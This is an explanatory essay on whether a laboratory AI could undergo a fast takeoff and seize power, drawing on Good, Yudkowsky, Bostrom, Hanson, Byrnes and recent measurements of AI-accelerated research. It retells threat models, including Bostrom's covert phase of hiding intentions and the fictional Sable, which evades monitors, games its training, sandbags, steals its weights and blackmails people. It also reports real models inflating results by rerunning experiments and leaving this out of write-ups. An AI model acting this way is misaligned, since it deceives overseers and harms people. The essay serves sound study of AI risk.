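# Could a laboratory AI quickly gain power over people? The fast-takeoff scenario and the conditions it needs

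## The scenario and the assumptions it contains

In writing about AI risk, a *takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A *fast takeoff* lasts minutes to weeks. In one well-known scenario, an AI goes through a fast takeoff and seizes power.

The scenario begins with a company or research group training a *laboratory AI*, a system that its developer has not yet released. The AI has few resources. At some point it becomes generally capable, meaning that it can learn almost any kind of intellectual work, including the design of AI systems. It uses that ability to improve itself, and within days it becomes a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. It also works out how people think and what motivates them. It persuades or tricks a few of them into helping, reaches the internet, gathers money and machines,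 and soon holds more power than any government. All this happens too quickly for anyone to respond in time.

Much of that story concerns the AI's own ability, and the rest concerns its surroundings. The AI needs *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment with AI systems. It also needs someone to talk to, and poorly guarded money or machines. Each of these is an *environmental assumption*, something the scenario requires of the AI's surroundings. Successive versions of the story have made quite different environmental assumptions.

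### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's week

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed a mechanism. He suggested that builders start with a machine that had only a small lizard's potential for intelligence. A machine with a human baby's potential would cost far more, but going on from there to a baby Newton would add little to the bill. The builders would teach that last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow.

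Later writers mostly quote Good's 1965 version of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

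The process is now called *recursive self-improvement*. An AI improves AI systems, including itself, and each improvement helps to make the next. Good's passage does not mention escape from a laboratory or persuasion. It also leaves a gap, because the ability to design a better machine is not enough to produce an explosion. Whether one happens depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible.

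In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared an AI's self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new fissions that one fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor layer by layer in Chicago, but when *k* reached 1.0006 in 1942, its output doubled every two minutes. If an AI's improvements behave the same way and each leads on average to 0.9994 others, the first one starts a chain of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, improvements, and then progress stops. If each leads on average to 1.0006 others, the chain never stops.

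The analogy shows how steady human effort could produce a sudden jump if AI research has such a threshold, but it cannot show that one exists. Research problems often get harder once people have solved the easy ones, whereas uranium atoms did not get harder to split during Fermi's experiment.

Yudkowsky called the belief that large computers make AI possible "an extremely questionable assumption". He argued that better machines only reduce how much researchers need to understand. In his view, the raw materials were already in wristwatches and dishwashers, and only a lack of knowledge kept humanity from the dangerous regime.

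The chapter's story starts with an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human brain, so that a year of thought takes 31 seconds. It learns to design proteins for specific purposes. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertised a 72-hour turnaround, and finds one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which takes instructions (perhaps from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker) and builds better machines, which build better ones. All this takes about a week, which gives the AI more than 19,000 years of thinking time.

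In this scenario, the AI has to persuade only one person, once, and has almost no room to experiment. With a three-day turnaround, it can place at most two orders in a week, so its design has to work almost at the first attempt. Yudkowsky offered the scenario only as one imaginable path and warned that every added detail makes a story less probable. The chapter argues that an AI that found one path blocked would choose another.

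### Bostrom's phases and superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had co-edited the 2008 volume, gave the scenario much of its present vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how little the system responds to that effort. Bostrom calls the expression qualitative, since nobody has units for any of the three quantities, but it shows where believers and sceptics disagree. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI's own work begins to contribute more to its improvement than people's work does. From then on, optimization power grows with the AI's intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance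 rises in proportion to intelligence, because the two increases cancel.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent, might well be low around human level. For example, programmers might lack a single insight, and the AI would quickly pass the human range once somebody found it. Spare hardware could also already be available. Bostrom therefore judged a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, less likely than a moderate one, over months or years, or a fast one, over minutes, hours or days.

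The takeover has four phases. Researchers first build a seed AI, a system that can begin to improve itself but still depends on them. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI takes over most of the work of improving itself and becomes "strongly superintelligent" by the end. In the covert preparation phase, it forms a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals and may hide its intentions from programmers who could shut it down. In the overt implementation phase, it no longer needs to hide.

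By then it has what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, lists intelligence amplification, social manipulation, hacking and technology research among them. The planning in the covert phase draws on another, strategizing. Social manipulation in Bostrom's broad sense covers *persuasion*, which is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, including *manipulation* in the narrower sense of persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their reasoning. An AI on an isolated computer might use social manipulation to get its gatekeepers to connect it to the internet. Once online, it could earn or steal money and buy more compute.

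In this version, the superpowers come after the intelligence explosion, so the AI needs no extra effort to become skilled with people. Bostrom supposes that a system good enough at improving itself can acquire the other superpowers too. This assumption leaves out the difficulty of practicing on people, who respond slowly and can't be returned to the same starting point for another attempt.

### Sable

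Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells the story at greater length and in a different order. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic has finished training a model, Sable, and sets it to work overnight on hard mathematics, using 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run most AI) for sixteen hours. Sable has no direct internet access. It spends part of the night developing new ways of thinking, in strings of numbers instead of words, until Galvanic's monitors no longer reliably detect thoughts of escape.

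Galvanic plans to train the model further in the morning, strengthening whatever reasoning led to good answers. Sable therefore repeats certain thoughts while it solves problems, and the engineers unwittingly train those thoughts into all later copies. Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, but chooses not to because a proof would attract attention. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

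The copies on customers' networks begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights, the eight terabytes of numbers that make up the model, and obtain 2,000 GPUs through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted server time. They also tamper with a smaller model, Sable-mini, just before Galvanic releases it to the public, which gives them access to huge numbers of people. For two months Sable-mini befriends lonely users, runs scams, takes remote freelance jobs and builds social media personas through human proxies. Later Sable sabotages rival developers and causes the release of an engineered virus, after which the survivors depend on AI for their medicine and much of their labour. Throughout this time Sable cannot safely redesign itself, because more training might change its goals. It doesn't understand its own workings well enough to do so until three years after it leaves the laboratory.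 An intelligence explosion then follows, and molecular factories appear within about a week.

Unlike Bostrom's AI, which becomes superintelligent and then takes power, Sable takes most of its power before it becomes superintelligent. Sable has to manage people, money and secrecy for three years with abilities well short of those it ends up with, so its surroundings matter far more.

The three versions also differ in what the AI has when the story opens.

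| | 2008 | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Unspecified, but fast enough for a mind at a million times human speed | A research project's computers; more for sale or theft online | 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours; later 2,000 of its own |
| Internet | Email from the outset | Possibly none until it persuades a gatekeeper or hacks its way out | No direct access in the laboratory; customers' networks after release |
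| People | One helper, whom it finds online | Its programmers and gatekeepers | Galvanic's engineers, then corporate customers, then the public |
| Money | Enough for laboratory orders and perhaps a bribe; source unstated | None; it earns or steals | None; it earns and steals |
| Time unobserved | About a week | A covert phase of no fixed length | One night, then about three years |

"Limited resources" does not describe Sable, in the last column, because although it owns nothing, it has the use of a very large data centre on its first night. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes by the makers of a video version, quotes the book's arithmetic: at a hundred vectors a second on each GPU, Sable produces over a trillion vectors, which would take a human thinking one word per vector fourteen thousand years. Sable later steals 2,000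 chips, a hundredth of the number Galvanic had let it use. The video makers removed some of Sable's other advantages. Their version reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind, and they think more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects general ability to need far less compute, which is closer to the 2008 version.

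In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, the authors say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events, so the data centre should not be read as a retreat from Yudkowsky's earlier view. They write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, and that the story could have skipped from the overnight test to superintelligence. They present only the ending as a prediction, and compare it to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where anyone can foresee who will win without being able to foresee Stockfish's moves.

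The comparison with Stockfish is fair within limits, but it assumes a normal starting position. Stockfish with only a king would lose to a competent club player who still had a queen. The scenario's environmental assumptions similarly specify what resources the AI has to work with.

### How soon, how fast, how concentrated

Arguments over the scenario often mix up three separate questions. One is how soon AI of roughly human level will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on compute trends put their central estimates in the 2030s. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. These dates don't imply anything about how long the takeoff would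 last, so the study treats its speed as a separate point of disagreement. Bostrom also distinguished timing from speed, writing that a takeoff might be a very long way off and still be over in days once it began.

A fast takeoff could involve one project or many. In a *local takeoff*, often called "foom", one project outgrows the rest of the world instead of many advancing together. The economist Robin Hanson, a persistent critic of this idea, describes it as follows. A small team and its AI start with resources and abilities that are tiny on a global scale. They find a big improvement in the AI's architecture, or the system crosses some threshold of size, and it becomes good enough to find several more improvements quickly, while other teams improve much less. Within hours to months (the upper end is longer than a fast takeoff as defined above), the AI is more effective than the rest of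 the world combined at one or more key tasks, such as stealing resources or innovating, and it uses that advantage to take over.

The scenario's demanding assumption is that one AI would outpace everybody else. A person can doubt this and still believe that machines will soon far surpass humans and that a world full of them will grow at a tremendous rate. Hanson doubts it, and therefore thinks most work on controlling future AI can wait. He challenged Yudkowsky on it in a 2008 blog debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He described a hypothetical company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance of success.

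Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 it showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson argued that good tools require thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky answered that the cases differ in how quickly a competitor's output improves its own ability. He argued that humans took over from other animals because their brains had this advantage, which Engelbart's team lacked. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the dispute depend on the speed of that feedback, which neither side had measured. Engelbart's team is also only one case, and its tools never invented anything themselves.

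The winner of a local takeoff would hold what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chose to. A fast takeoff makes such a lead easier to get because rivals have less time to copy, but does not guarantee it, because several laboratories could make the same leap in the same month. A slow takeoff can also produce one. Sable's rise takes three years, and it stays ahead by wrecking its competitors' training runs.

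### The steps and what they lean on

Yudkowsky's warning about added detail applies to the whole scenario. If it needs five independent conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance of holding, all five will hold only about a third of the time. Believers can answer that there are many routes through every step. If a step has ten independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is almost 90 per cent. These figures are invented, and the choice between the two calculations depends on whether the routes really are independent. They are not if they all run through the same *chokepoint*, a point that nobody can pass without separate approval, identity checks or physical access.

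| Step | Environmental assumption |
|---|---|
| General ability | One project has enough compute within reach, both to run the AI and to test improvements to it |
| Knowledge of the world | Existing records, plus reasoning, can largely replace slow physical experiments |
| Skill with people | The AI has people to practise on and gets *feedback*, information about whether an attempt worked that it can use to do better next time; or written records make practice unnecessary |
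| Influence | People with something useful to give will listen, and nobody warns them or cuts the connection |
| Resources | Some route to money, machines and authority avoids every working chokepoint |

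## Gaining general ability with little computing power

A laboratory AI needs computing power to run, and more to test changes to its own design. In older versions of the fast-takeoff scenario, the project has little for either. It can still succeed if better software makes up for the missing hardware and each software improvement helps produce the next. Researchers have tried to quantify both conditions.

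### When improvements compound

Nobody can directly measure recalcitrance, the divisor in Bostrom's relation, so people who model AI research often use a returns parameter, *r*, instead. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software that is twice as efficient does the same work on half the chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If inputs double every year while efficiency triples, which is about 1.6 doublings, *r* is about 1.6.

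Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Each time software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast. The next doubling is also harder, though, and takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives the change in waiting time:

time for one doubling ÷ time for the doubling before it = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

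When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first takes 3 months, the second takes 2.4 and the third 1.9, and the infinite series adds up to a little under 15 months. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows but never stops.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) if the first takes 3 months |
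|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 13 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 13 months |

No real process doubles infinitely often, so the finite total only means that progress would hit some other limit, such as the physics of the chips, before the 15 months were up. Bostrom's two cases fit on the same scale if software efficiency stands in for intelligence. Constant recalcitrance, which gave exponential growth, corresponds to an *r* of 1, and recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence, which gave linear growth, corresponds to an *r* of 0.5.

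An explosion of this kind is much slower than the one in the scenario. At an *r* of 1.5, the series lasts almost five times as long as its first doubling, so a takeoff of four weeks would need a first doubling in under six days. A larger *r* shortens the series only up to a point. Whatever the value of *r*, the AI works only twice as fast after each doubling, so no doubling can take less than half as long as the one before it, and the series must last at least twice as long as its first doubling. Progress is fastest at the end. In the 15-month example, everything after the tenth doubling fits into about six weeks, and whether that counts as a fast takeoff depends on how capable the AI already was when those six weeks began.

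Estimates of *r* are also biased, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which each input passes through only part of the model. In his invented numbers, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations (individual calculations) and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A company that discovers the method and then scales up its compute will credit the algorithm with a gain that came partly from the added chips. That part of the gain would be missing in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

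Davidson calculates the correction for an imaginary company that triples its training compute in a year. The year's new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones at the new scale, but only 2.5 times at the old scale. That is about a quarter fewer doublings, which would lower an *r* of 1.5 to 1.1, or an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, below the threshold. Davidson guesses that the real effect is much smaller, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, when compute has hardly grown. This is plausible for a leading laboratory, though only unpublished company data could confirm it. A project that never gets near 10^25 operations has a different problem, because it would get only the 1.1 in the illustration, not the 4.

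### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Twice as many AI researchers won't do twice as much research if they are all waiting for the same machines. Economists describe the problem with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer holds back the other. With equal weights, an elasticity of one half, and labour and compute both set to 1 at the start, the standard formula becomes:

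research output = 2 × labour × compute ÷ (labour + compute)

Ten times the labour raises output from 1 to 1.8, and a million times the labour raises it to just under 2, which is the limit. Once research is close to that limit, better software no longer speeds it up, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last. At an *r* of 1.5, that is 1.6 times as long, compared with 0.79 times before, so the explosion disappears even though *r* has not changed.

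Better software should also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more of them. How much this helps depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two specifications. In the baseline, which uses each laboratory's research compute as it stands, labour and compute came out as substitutes, which leaves room for an explosion driven by software alone. In the alternative, which accounts for the increasing compute needed to run experiments at the scale of the best models, they came out as complements, which makes such an explosion very hard to get. The data provide little evidence about what would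 happen if one input grew a millionfold while the other stayed fixed, because all four companies were hiring people and buying chips at the same time.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but by less and less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this case for technology in general and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for around 70 per cent of R&D spending in US data. A thousandfold increase in cognitive labour, with laboratories and equipment unchanged, would then multiply research effort by about 125. AI research relies more on machines than most R&D, so the weight for labour is probably lower there.

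A project with few chips does badly in all three cases. If labour and compute are complements, its output can never exceed twice its compute in the formula above. If they are substitutes, more labour could in principle make up for the missing experiments, but AI researchers also run on chips, so the project is short of labour too.

### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, does not share the assumption behind these models that AI will keep improving roughly as it has so far. Byrnes doubts that large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting human-written text, will ever become superintelligent, and expects somebody to find a very different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. It would have what Byrnes calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which LLMs lack.

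Byrnes argues from the human brain and regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, made of 100 million repeating units with about six layers each. The design has to fit into a rather small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Yet with that one design, unmodified, humans invented farming, science and rockets. People steering an unfamiliar robot by remote control get much better at it within hours, and Byrnes expects the same of the future AI, without a separate research project for robotics or any other skill.

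Byrnes guesses, based on opinions about what the brain computes, that AI of human level and human speed would need roughly one consumer gaming GPU, both to run and to train from scratch. That is a thousandth of the training compute that LLMs were using in 2022. Byrnes also expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks. Both guesses can be right only if the system learns from less experience than a person does, or if training is spread over more hardware. If one chip runs the system at human speed, fitting twenty years of experience into two weeks takes about 520 chips, which a small company could still buy. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method became known, which would make monitoring the largest data centres nearly useless.

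Byrnes's estimate of the human effort needed is also low, at 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. The LLM-based scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years in the same gap. The estimates differ because the two kinds of system would learn differently. LLMs pick up a great deal of human knowledge early by imitating text, so they become useful long before they can match a good scientist. A brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, and for most of that time it would look unimpressive next to an LLM. Byrnes thinks that whatever finally got it to human understanding would take it well past that level with little more than extra training time. The precedent is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from random play. Once researchers had done the hard work of getting such a program to the level of a skilled human, making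 it far better took very little more.

Recursive self-improvement hardly matters in this version. Forecasters who expect a rapid takeoff from LLMs generally think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that optimization power will rise faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low all the way from the new algorithm's first impressive result to superintelligence, so an ordinary amount of effort will be enough. An AI good enough to transform AI research would already be just as good at everything else, and its work on itself would only shorten the last part of an already short process. The whole process might take anything from no time to two years. Only the low end of that range is a fast takeoff, in which a single training run produces both the first impressive result and superintelligence, perhaps in the same week.

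The brain proves that general intelligence can run on very modest hardware. It is much weaker evidence about how long people will take to build such intelligence, because a simple design can take an enormous search to find, as it did for evolution. Byrnes accepts this for the period before the new approach attracts attention, so the disagreement is over the 0 to 30 person-years of work that follow.

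### The case for gradual progress

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case against a sudden jump in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He argues that many people want powerful AI and will pay for it, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse system before anyone builds an extremely capable one, and the slightly worse system will already be changing the world. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would still be fast by ordinary standards, since a doubling takes more than twenty years at recent growth rates.

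Christiano also thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading. Evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so a fairly small change could greatly improve it. But AI developers are already working hard on the abilities that matter.

The same reasoning counts against a sudden jump in ability when AI reaches human level. Developers can enlarge a program, speed it up and copy it, but no one can do these things with a brain. They would use these advantages early to make a flawed system useful, rather than wait until it had reached human level by other means.

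Byrnes replies that gradual progress would require a bottleneck that is slow to remove. If the AI is easy to enlarge, speed up and copy, the bottleneck must be something else. The AI would also have to do impressive things despite this bottleneck, yet remain short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes cannot think of a bottleneck that would have this effect. If developers did get stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers on how the brain works.

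On the usual account, LLMs have improved through many algorithmic changes, most of them small, which have added up to a gain of many orders of magnitude. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes calls this account somewhat misleading and attributes whatever is true in it to LLMs' dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share. That may be right, but nobody has built such a system, so nobody can check which difficulties it would avoid.

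AlphaZero is also a weaker precedent for this scenario than it seems. It surpassed the best human chess players within hours, but its developer, DeepMind, used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games, and a computer can simulate chess perfectly. AlphaZero learned so quickly partly because it had abundant computing power and practice, and the small project in the scenario can't count on having either.

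Byrnes concedes that sudden leaps are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. Proposed exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and (arguably) nuclear chain reactions. These examples show that a good idea can go unused for years, but suitcase design did not attract the billions of dollars a year now spent on AI research.

Within LLMs, the record supports Christiano's view. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training, and it is regular enough for researchers to forecast a model's strength from it. Anthropic's curve falls over time, as does the one OpenAI published a month earlier. But these curves cover only one kind of algorithm, so they can't rule out a better kind,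 and Byrnes would say that the next algorithm starts a new curve.

Byrnes's predictions about LLMs have fared worse. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to remain a mundane research aid, like programming software, and thought existing human knowledge was a natural ceiling for them. The first prediction already looks wrong, because AI has become much more than a mundane aid in AI research.

### How much of the research AI now does

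The best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. Its team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

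*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. (On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Its authors write for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4 per cent. The METR result was their main reason for moving their forecasts much earlier.

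The number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. The team saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check METR's finding on bottlenecks, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two specifications differ.

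Doubling a laboratory's pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of its researchers, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress on its own. Software progress in turn depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster work also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to around 10 times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

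Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers start working faster has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute then causes some of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but compute for experiments is budgeted separately. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, ten times the labour alone gives 3.5 times the progress, while ten times the labour and compute gives ten times the progress. After accounting for the extra R&D compute, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half.

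None of these estimates shows whether *r* is above 1, because *r* concerns what happens when compute stays constant, and Anthropic's compute has been growing. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year.

They also describe AI that works alongside several thousand people's accumulated experience and a very large budget. The laboratory AI in the scenario has to do the research on its own, and AI's results are much poorer under that condition. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 the task of inventing a new *post-training* method. Post-training is further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. The benchmark was a method people had recently invented, which neither model had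 seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours to come up with ideas, test them and write up the result, without internet access.

Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but both models still fell short of it. Owen and Bye infer that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

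The false claims matter especially for recursive self-improvement, because an AI that fools itself or its developers about which changes worked will base the next round of improvements on noise. A large laboratory can catch such errors by checking the work, though this takes time. A lone AI with little computing power would have fewer runs to spare for checking.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a newsletter account of two case studies, reaches a similar conclusion about questions with no ready-made score. Researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and asked the paper's authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

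These were small tests, and their findings may not hold for long. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. For now, though, AI appears to do far more to increase a well-equipped team's output than to replace the team.

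### The price of a frontier model, and of finding out how to make one

Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A gaming GPU running at 10^14 operations a second would take about 32,000 years.

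On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) described the figure as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large data centres, because smaller and less visible ones might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that a claim about "most" models leaves open the possibility that the strongest ones used more. Either way, many companies and nearly all governments could afford $140 million. The work would be out of reach for a handful of people with ordinary means unless Byrnes is right about the algorithm.

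The training run is also a small part of a laboratory's costs. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's chips and data centres cost it almost $10 billion, by Josh You's figures, or about 70 times the cost of that run. Some of this pays for serving customers, but much of it pays for research. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because laboratories use compute to find the algorithms. A small project could copy a published algorithm at a fraction of the cost of discovering it, but copying would not give the project the lead over everyone else that a local takeoff requires.

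Larsen and Dean (2026) give a rough idea of how a shortage of compute would affect a leading laboratory. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also written for the AI Futures Project, they estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example starts at 64 per cent, so it would lose about three quarters of its research compute and still reach an intelligence explosion.

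A small project has far less than a quarter of the leader's compute. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, a project with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute and the same amount of labour would progress at about one sixtieth of the leader's pace. But its AI researchers also need chips, so it would have less labour too. With a ten-thousandth of both compute and labour, it would progress at a ten-thousandth of the leader's pace.

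An AI inside a leading laboratory is much better placed than the small project's AI, even though it owns no more. Its developers also want better AI, so they already pay for the chips, run its experiments and check the results. Until it starts to hide what it is doing, it can improve AI systems by doing the job they have given it.

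## How far reasoning can replace experiments

An AI that works on AI can run most of its experiments on the chips it already uses, but other parts of the scenario depend on the world outside the computer. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, for example, the AI's proteins have to fold and fit together as planned. Believers think a sufficiently capable AI could work out most of what it needs from data that people have already collected. Sceptics think it would have to try things and wait for the results, as human scientists do, so the scenario would take months or years instead of days.

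### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, made the sceptical case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its situation, meaning the body, surroundings and culture it works in, and that people's surroundings now hold them back more than their brains do. A better brain on its own would therefore achieve little. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

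One of Chollet's arguments is mathematical. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, and Chollet concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including those with no regularities at all, whereas people live in a very regular one. He gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession says:

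probability that the next flip is heads = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 probability of heads on the next toss. It adapts to any bias without needing it specified in advance, so it can work for many different coins.

The coin also shows when reasoning can replace data. If it lands heads 73 per cent of the time and is otherwise random, Laplace's rule takes a couple of hundred flips to get close to that figure. A cleverer observer could not reliably find it from ten flips, because ten flips don't contain enough information. But if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a person spots the pattern within a dozen flips, while Laplace's rule keeps giving a probability of about 50 per cent. Better reasoning reduces the data needed here because the first few flips already show the pattern. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) models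 an agent that reasons by probability and argues that there are important limits to how far it can improve its predictions by modifying itself.

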